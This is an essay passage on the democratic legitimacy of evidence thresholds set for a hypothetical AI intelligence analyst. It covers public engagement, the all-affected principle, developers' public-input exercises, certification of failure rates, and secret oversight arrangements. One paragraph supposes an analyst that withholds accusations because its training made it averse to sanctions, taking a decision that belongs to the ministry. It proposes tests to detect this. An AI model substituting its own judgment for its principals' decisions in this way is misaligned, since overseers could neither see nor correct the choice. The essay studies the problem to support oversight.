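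Her view explains ordinary government better than the strict democratic argument does, because nobody could ask the public about every customs form that an AI analyst discards. But the choice between thresholds of 0.20 and 0.44 for sanctions determines whether a town loses its jobs, and neither number follows from a principle of equality or impartiality. If officials should leave such balancing to politics, as Heath thinks, a legislature should set the threshold or at least the range in which it may fall.

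### Would an AI analyst pass as a civil servant?

An agency can constrain an AI analyst more tightly than a human one in some ways. It can record every instruction, limit which files the system reads and run the same case again. But models don't reliably apply a threshold stated in words. An update from the vendor could also change how the analyst treats thousands of cases at once, so the agency would need to test each new version before relying on it.

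It is easier to check whether an analyst keeps to its role if somebody has written the role down. Suppose the agency has told the analyst to report what is the case and how likely it is. An analyst that leaves out the port because the claim falls below an approved threshold is doing its job, but one that leaves it out because its training has made it averse to sanctions has made a decision that belongs to the ministry. The two reports would look the same. To tell them apart, testers could check whether the analyst still leaves out a port when the evidence is much stronger.

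They could also test impartiality by giving the analyst the same file twice, naming a rival's port in one copy and an ally's in the other. If the analyst's probability changes, they would have to work out whether the name is real evidence, since some states do smuggle more than others. If only the threshold changes, the analyst is favoring one of the countries.

An AI analyst is most likely to fail at being independent from politicians. Hilligardt explains that in the early days of modern democracies, politicians appointed civil servants themselves and often gave the jobs to relatives and protégés. Many countries later gave their officials more independence, partly because this system was inefficient and corrupt. A minister who can rewrite an AI analyst's instructions, or replace it with a more agreeable model, has something close to the power those politicians had over civil servants. The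 analyst could serve as a check on the minister only if somebody else, such as an independent inspector, controlled its thresholds.

*Science and Democracy*, Hilligardt and Wilholt's handbook chapter on the state of the debate, explains that scientists' independence matters because citizens need reliable knowledge to pursue their interests through politics. They can't get it if politicians control what scientists find. The chapter derives two further duties from this role for science, to respond to the public's values and to treat people justly.

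These duties can conflict, because responding to the public may mean accepting instructions from the politicians it elected. Hilligardt and Wilholt quote the German liberal Julius Fröbel, who in 1846 wanted majorities to rule "in the realm of ends" and freedom to rule in the realm of theory. A threshold doesn't fit fully in either realm, since setting one means weighing ends while judging evidence. One option is to let public institutions choose the loss ratio but not the probability. Schroeder likewise says that the public shouldn't vote on whether carbon dioxide causes warming, and Douglas argues that inquiry has different norms from democratic politics, and that a society must protect those norms if inquiry is to work.

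Some critics whom Hilligardt and Wilholt discuss think the whole debate relies on an idealized picture of citizens. Political and religious loyalties strongly influence how even well-informed people respond to scientific information. A survey about the port might therefore measure what people think of the government more than how they weigh errors. Followers of the political theorist Chantal Mouffe would add that no agreement on values should be beyond challenge. That suggests giving thresholds an expiry date, so that a legislature has to reconsider them every few years even if nobody complains.

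An AI analyst in a tax or benefits office could meet most of Hilligardt's tests if the office published its thresholds and people could appeal to a human official. An analyst that writes secret intelligence reports would have more trouble, because citizens can't object to decisions they never hear about, and Hilligardt says that giving officials discretion shouldn't remove the channels through which citizens can object to particular decisions.

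### The company that trained the analyst

Hilligardt limits her account to publicly funded research at public institutions and to research that regulators rely on. She excludes commercial research because companies follow different principles, rules and norms. She would ask which work should stay in public hands, which work companies can do, and how the state can constrain them, rather than ask companies to behave like public servants.

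A private developer can't defend its model's default threshold by pointing out that civil servants also use discretion. Civil servants' discretion is legitimate because they work within an institution that has a public role and is accountable to the rest of the state. If an agency adopts the default without examining it, a company outside that institution has made the agency's value choice for it.

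The agency can adopt a threshold as its own by testing the model and then approving or changing the threshold. It has much less control over the choices the developer made in training, and it can't rerun the training. For work where people could lose their income or liberty, a government could require vendors to meet public standards for training, or it could train its own model. Training its own model would be expensive, and public ownership wouldn't guarantee that anyone had thought about false alarms.

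Training the public's values into the model, as Schroeder's proposal might seem to allow, would work poorly for a developer that sells the same model in ten countries. Such a developer serves ten publics, and some of its clients may not be democracies. It would do better to make the loss ratio adjustable and require each client to name the law or public body that set it. If a ministry could name only its own minister, it would have to say so in the report.

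## How could affected people be given a say, even when the work is secret?

A ministry can say that its loss ratio comes from the public only if somebody has asked people how bad they think each kind of error is. Elliott's condition of engagement is about asking them. Kourany (2018), in *Adding to the Tapestry*, summarizes it as scrutiny by the right people, meaning everyone affected by the research or invested in it.

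Elliott thinks engagement gives people a fair way to settle disagreements and can also help them work out together which value judgments are easiest to justify. It can also correct plain mistakes. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, fallout landed on sheep pastures in Cumbria, in northern England. Government experts kept changing their advice to the farmers and ignored what the farmers knew about their own land. The experts' remedy for the contaminated soil did further harm.

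### Four routes, and a problem with all of them

Elliott's book describes four routes to engagement: bottom-up, top-down, interdisciplinary, and through institutions and laws.

In the bottom-up route, citizens organize and demand a hearing. One of Elliott's examples is the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, whose activism influenced research on AIDS drugs. In the late 1980s its members, many of them dying, argued that US regulators demanded too much proof before patients could have new drugs. They thought missing a drug that worked was far worse than taking one that didn't, so they wanted a lower threshold. The people living around the foreign port can't run a campaign like this, because they don't know the threshold exists.

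In the top-down route, officials might convene a mini-public, a small group of citizens usually chosen by lot. In one version, the deliberative poll, organizers survey a random sample, brief the participants, let them argue in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Electric utilities in Texas did this with their customers in the late 1990s, and the share willing to pay a little more for renewable energy rose from about half to more than four in five. Ordinary people can evidently answer questions about trade-offs with some help. But these events usually take the experts' findings as fixed, so a panel on port sanctions could choose a loss ratio but probably wouldn't hear about the filter that discards customs forms.

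Interdisciplinary engagement brings in researchers from other fields. An intelligence agency could ask an economist who studies port towns to review its definition of arms. Engagement with institutions and laws changes the rules that experts work under, for example through a statute on sanctions. These two routes are the easiest to combine with secrecy, but they can leave the residents without a representative of their own in the discussion.

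Kourany has long objected that the results of engagement exercises vary greatly with who takes part and which procedures they follow. In her comments on Elliott's book, she adds that before such an exercise can begin, somebody has to decide whose views count, whether they count equally with one another and with the scientists' views, and how freely the organizers may edit or interpret them. These are questions about fairness and respect, so answering them requires some ethical principles. She suggests that Elliott could get them from a theory such as John Rawls's, which would favor arrangements that protect the least advantaged.

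Suppose a panel of 100 people has to choose a threshold for accusing ports. The citizens of the ministry's country all favor 0.33, and the port residents all favor 0.75. If the panel has 60 citizens and 40 residents, a majority vote sets the threshold at 0.33, and the analyst, whose estimate is 0.40, asserts the claim. If those numbers are reversed, the vote sets the threshold at 0.75 and the analyst withholds the claim. If the organizers average the answers instead, the threshold is about 0.50 even with 60 citizens, and the analyst withholds the claim. An organizer who knew roughly what each group thought could get either result by choosing who sits on the panel or how to combine their answers.

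Elliott accepts that results vary in this way, but not that one of his conditions is more fundamental than the others. He hopes that people will agree more easily on what fair engagement looks like than on each value judgment in science. He also admits that he doesn't work out in his book which forms of engagement suit which circumstances.

His hope is reasonable for many disputes. Ranchers and wolf-watchers, for example, could perhaps agree to draw names from the same electoral roll. The hope is less convincing for the port, because the ministry and the residents disagree about whose losses matter, and they would have the same disagreement when deciding whom to invite.

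### Who counts as affected?

Kourany asks whose views count. Many democratic theorists would answer with the all-affected principle, which says that everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren 2017) traces the principle's appeal to a basic intuition about what democracy is good for, namely that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives.

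A rival to the all-affected principle gives a say to everyone who must obey a government. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, illustrates it with Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that if women could go to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature. The port's residents don't have to obey the ministry's laws, so this principle gives them no say. The all-affected principle seems to include them, because it covers anyone a decision affects.

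However, it is hard to know who a decision will affect before it is made. If the analyst asserts the claim and sanctions follow, the residents lose their jobs. If the analyst withholds the claim and the port is guilty, people die in the war. If only those harmed by the actual decision deserve a say, the ministry could find out whom to consult only after it had decided.

Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), concluded that the all-affected-interests principle must cover everyone whom any possible decision could affect. Because money or time spent on one thing could always have gone to something else, nearly everybody has a possible interest in nearly everything. Goodin therefore wrote, in a passage that Lagerspetz quotes, that ideally nearly everyone on earth would vote on nearly every question, wherever it arose. He knew this was impractical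 and wanted institutions that came as close as possible.

Lagerspetz replies that people liked the principle because they expected to use it to draw the boundaries of a democracy, but on Goodin's reading they can't. They also can't use it to tell which smaller group would be the next best choice. If the whole world can't vote on a matter, the nation isn't automatically a better choice than the town.

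Lagerspetz also worries about including too many people. Suppose a decision affects a thousand people, but a million others can vote on it too. Goodin thought this would be harmless, because people with nothing at stake would vote at random and their votes would cancel out. Lagerspetz answers that real people often vote on trivial interests or old prejudices. Even if the million did vote at random, their votes wouldn't reliably cancel out. The gap between the two sides would typically be around a thousand votes, and the thousand affected people would lose about one time in six even if they all voted the same way.

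In the port case, the threshold for accusation matters a great deal to people who make their living from ports that might be accused and to people whom smuggled arms might kill. Inviting both groups, regardless of the eventual decision, would avoid Goodin's puzzle without requiring a vote of the whole world. Lagerspetz's own version of the principle covers only people whose interests a decision is likely to affect significantly. That would exclude most of humanity here, though somebody would have to decide what "significantly" means.

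The two groups needn't have equal votes. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, find it more natural to give people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them. They point out that some institutions already do roughly this, such as parent-teacher associations, which are for the parents and teachers at one school rather than the whole neighborhood. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss another scheme, in which everyone gets the same total voting power and can divide it among decisions as they like. A crane operator could use most of hers on port sanctions, while someone in an inland town could save his for other decisions.

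A foreign ministry is unlikely to give foreigners votes, but Fung and Gray recognize other forms of influence, including a right to speak before a council and a legal duty on decision-makers to review how their decisions affect people. Some theorists use the principle that affected people should have influence only to identify decisions to investigate, namely those that harm people who had no influence over them. An AI analyst could similarly mark every report in which most of the loss from a false alarm would fall outside the client's state, so that an inspector could look at those reports first.

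These ideas partly answer the question about people abroad that Schroeder put off. They don't fully cover people whom a report names. If the report calls the harbor master a smuggler, it harms one identifiable man, who might be able to rebut the claim with evidence the analyst never saw, such as a shipping contract. He needs a hearing more than a vote on the threshold, and he would still need that hearing if the whole town had helped to choose the threshold.

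### What developers have asked the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) starts from a growing consensus that developers shouldn't be the only ones deciding how language models behave. It describes an experiment that Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. About 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography, helped to "pick rules for our AI Chatbot!". They used Polis, an online deliberation platform, where they could vote on existing rules or add their own (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023).

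Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the public's rules. Huang and colleagues found that it showed less bias across nine social dimensions and performed equally well on tasks. Public input had a smaller effect on the models Anthropic sold. In 2024 the company added one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

The participants chose general principles, and one of the popular ones favored balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation. The ministry could accept that principle with a threshold of 0.20, and the residents could accept it with a threshold of 0.75. Nobody asked the participants how many false accusations they would accept to catch one real offender, and the test for social bias doesn't measure how a model handles that trade-off.

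OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more international exercise. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States and all able to read English. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and explained each ranking. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, and compared the model's rankings with the participants'.

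People agreed with the reasoning model about 80 percent of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, chance agreement would be 50 percent. Agreement was high on honesty and humility, including the rule about expressing uncertainty, and lower on political content, sexual content and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the reasoning model interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect what the model had already learned about people's preferences, rather than their approval of the Model Spec.

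OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec, which sets rules for a commercial product. After an internal review, the company adopted some of the changes, deferred others and rejected the rest. It didn't check the final proposals with the participants, and it warns that a largely automated process may not be legitimate enough.

It didn't produce a threshold either. Participants judged each behavior in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, which OpenAI lists as a limitation of the study. An earlier pilot with the same nonprofit came somewhat closer to the subject of errors. OpenAI Forum's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* reports that members of the US public ranked the risks of AI, and that the results were meant to inform tests and criteria for releasing models. But a ranking of risks doesn't show how much of one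 risk people would accept to reduce another.

OpenAI's method could measure thresholds with a small change. Organizers could show people two versions of the port report, one that includes the accusation and one that leaves it out, state the probability that the accusation is true, and ask which version they prefer. They would then repeat the question at different probabilities. Someone who prefers to leave the accusation out at 0.30 and include it at 0.50 has a threshold between the two. Participants would need to know what happens to a port after an accusation, and they should have time to discuss it, because otherwise their answers would mostly reflect first impressions.

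In the largest recent exercise, published in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI. Almost half put curing diseases among their top three hopes, and 64 percent feared that people would lose their jobs because of AI. A sample that large can show how opinion varies from state to state, but questions about hopes and fears don't measure a loss ratio, which is how bad people think one kind of error is compared with the other.

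### A cutoff in Allegheny County

Since 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a tool with an explicit cutoff to screen reports that a child may be in danger. When someone calls the county's hotline, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool searches county records and gives the hotline worker a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the child will be living away from home within two years. The highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor decides otherwise. Lowering the cutoff would reach more children who need help, but it would also send investigators to more families who had done nothing wrong.

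The county held public meetings and commissioned an outside ethical review. Parents and advocates could object to the tool, the records it used and its effect on poor and Black families. But officials and the researchers who built the tool chose the cutoff, and the people at the meetings didn't vote on how many needless investigations they would accept to protect one child. It is hard to tell how much the meetings changed the tool, because the county has also revised it for technical reasons.

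The Allegheny case may not be a good guide to AI analysts. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five types, from hand-coded rules to AI agents. In its sample of research papers, 41 percent drew broader conclusions than the systems they studied could support. Allegheny's tool produces one number for the same question every day, so a public meeting could discuss where to set the threshold. A general-purpose model keeps getting new questions, and no county could hold a meeting about each, so the county would first have to group the questions into classes.

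### A failure rate that somebody must set in public

A 2026 proposal would make a decision of this kind compulsory. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, complain that laws such as the EU's AI Act require developers to keep risks acceptable without saying what number counts as acceptable. They propose a certificate that a system must earn in two stages:

1. A competent authority publicly fixes an acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it.
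2. Testers sample the system's behavior under those conditions and calculate an upper bound on its true failure rate. The system passes only if the bound is no higher than the acceptable rate.

Levy and Perl take aviation as their model, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. That limit is a choice, reached through decades of expert deliberation and public commitment. They therefore argue that society, not the developer, must set the acceptable failure rate through legitimate deliberation before testing begins. The rate and its justification would go on record, where the people affected could contest them.

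They don't say how to conduct the deliberation, which they consider a question of governance rather than engineering. That is reasonable for an engineering paper, but it leaves open Kourany's questions about who takes part and how much each person counts.

The same order of events would suit AI analysts. An agency could be barred from using an analyst for sanctions until a public body had set the loss ratio. But a failure rate is a poor substitute for a threshold, because it describes a whole batch of outputs while a threshold applies to each claim. Suppose an authority allows 10 percent of an analyst's assertions to be false. The analyst asserts 100 claims, 90 with a 0.99 probability of being true and ten with a 0.40 probability. On average about seven will be false, so the analyst should pass. Yet each of those ten accusations is more likely false than true, and one of them could harm a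 port's residents however accurate the other 90 claims are.

An analyst that asserted nothing would also pass, since it would never make a false accusation. The authority would therefore need a second limit, on misses, and to choose the two limits together it would again have to decide how bad each error is. The safest course would be to set the loss ratio, derive the threshold from it, and use failure rates only to check whether the analyst applies that threshold.

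The testing method has problems too. It measures how often small changes to an input, such as glare on a camera lens, make a system change a correct answer. Its guarantee assumes that certain confidence scores follow a bell curve, but Levy and Perl report that language models' scores often don't when testers add typing errors. Their worked example, a car's emergency brake, is only a proof of concept.

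The number of tests is less of an obstacle for analysts than for aircraft. Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many tests a certificate requires. If no test fails, it takes about 920 tests to show with 99 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 5 percent, and more than two billion billion to show that it is at most one in a billion.

One part of the method would suit intelligence work, where testers rarely know the right answers. They could give the analyst the same port file many times, with different formatting or a few misspelled names, and count how often the claim about the port crosses the threshold. Such changes shouldn't affect the result, and testers can check whether they do without knowing if the claim is true.

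### Setting thresholds in public and applying them in secret

A government can't ask the port's residents about its report without revealing that it suspects the port. It can still give outsiders some control in several ways.

| Arrangement | What the public controls | What an adversary could exploit | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public threshold for a class of question, applied in secret | The threshold, if a legislature or public panel sets it | A rough idea of how much evidence leads to action | Yes, for some wiretaps and drone strikes, but apparently not for intelligence reports |
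| Oversight by legislators | Who sits in the legislature | Leaks by members or their staff | Yes, in many democracies |
| Citizen panel with security clearance | The decisions that the law gives the panel | Members whom it could bribe or threaten | Apparently only as an idea |
| Later publication | Nothing at the time, but possibly the next set of rules | Old sources and methods that are still in use | Yes, often after decades |

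The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 is a working example of the first arrangement. Congress debated and published the probable-cause standard for wiretapping a suspected foreign agent, and a special court applies it almost entirely in secret.

A government can weaken a public standard by changing where it applies, as the United States did with drone strikes. In 2013 the Obama administration announced that outside "areas of active hostilities" it would strike only with near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. The executive wrote this rule itself, so the public could read it but had no say in it. In 2017 the Trump administration classified parts of Yemen and Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which allowed looser rules there. A ministry could likewise avoid a public threshold by reclassifying a port.

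Publishing a threshold would help smugglers a little. A smuggler who knows that sanctions require a probability of 0.50 still doesn't know that the analyst's current estimate is 0.40, or which photographs it rests on. He could split his cargo among five ports to spread suspicion among them, but he might do that anyway. A rival who wanted to frame an innocent port would have a better idea of how much forged evidence to plant. Publishing the filter that discards customs forms would be much more dangerous, because smugglers could then write forms that the filter throws away. So a government could publish its loss ratio and keep its filters secret, though this would leave many smaller value judgments hidden.

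Citizens could set a threshold without seeing secrets. Organizers could give a mini-public, a panel of citizens chosen by lot, a file about an invented port, explain the effects of sanctions and of smuggled arms, and ask how sure the government should be before it acts. They could include foreigners by drawing lots in port towns in several countries and among people who had fled wars, without telling anyone which real port was under suspicion. This would suit the all-affected principle, which holds that people affected by a decision should have a say in it, since at that stage almost any port might be the next one accused. No government seems to have tried this for intelligence work, and a ministry could still ignore the panel's answer unless a law made it binding.

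Applying a threshold does require access to secret information, but ordinary citizens can be trusted with some of it. An American federal grand jury, for example, consists of 16 to 23 citizens who meet in private and decide whether there is probable cause to charge somebody. But a panel that reviewed intelligence reports would probably have to pass a security check. That check could easily exclude people with relatives abroad, who are the most likely to know what sanctions would do to a foreign town. Kourany's objection would be especially strong here, because the agency under review might also have a say in who passed the check.

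Oversight by legislators is easier to arrange, since committees in the US Congress have overseen intelligence agencies since the 1970s. They can demand the AI analyst's thresholds and hold hearings, but they depend on the agencies for information. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly searched computers used by Senate staff who were investigating the agency. Committees might depend less on the agencies if the AI analyst's records went automatically to a system the committees controlled.

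The agency could appoint a cleared lawyer to argue for the port's residents. Britain has used such lawyers, called "special advocates", in secret hearings since the late 1990s. They represent people who can't see the evidence against them, and they generally can't speak freely with those people after reading it themselves. Lagerspetz wouldn't call this participation, because people can't authorize a representative they have never heard of. He makes that point about future generations, and he allows that such representation may still lead to better decisions. The residents' lawyer could at least ask why the analyst believed an informant with a grudge.

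Foreigners on one United Nations sanctions list already have something stronger. People listed for links to al-Qaida or Islamic State can ask an independent Ombudsperson to review their case. The Ombudsperson can see confidential information if the government that holds it agrees. The published standard for the review is whether there is enough information to provide a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. A recommendation to remove someone takes effect unless every member of the sanctions committee opposes it or the matter goes to the Security Council. A similar procedure would help the harbor master if the ministry's sanctions named him, but probably not his neighbors, who would not be on the list. The review also begins only after the sanctions do.

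Publication comes later still. The United States automatically declassifies many secret records after 25 years, with exceptions, by which time a dockworker who lost her job at 40 would be 65. But each year an agency could publish how many accusations its analyst had made, the range of probabilities behind them, and how many had since turned out to be false. These figures wouldn't identify any port, and a smuggler would learn almost nothing from them. A legislature could use them to see whether a threshold of 0.20 was producing more mistaken sanctions than it had expected. The agency would have to recheck its past accusations to find the false ones, though, and it has little reason to do that unless the law requires it.
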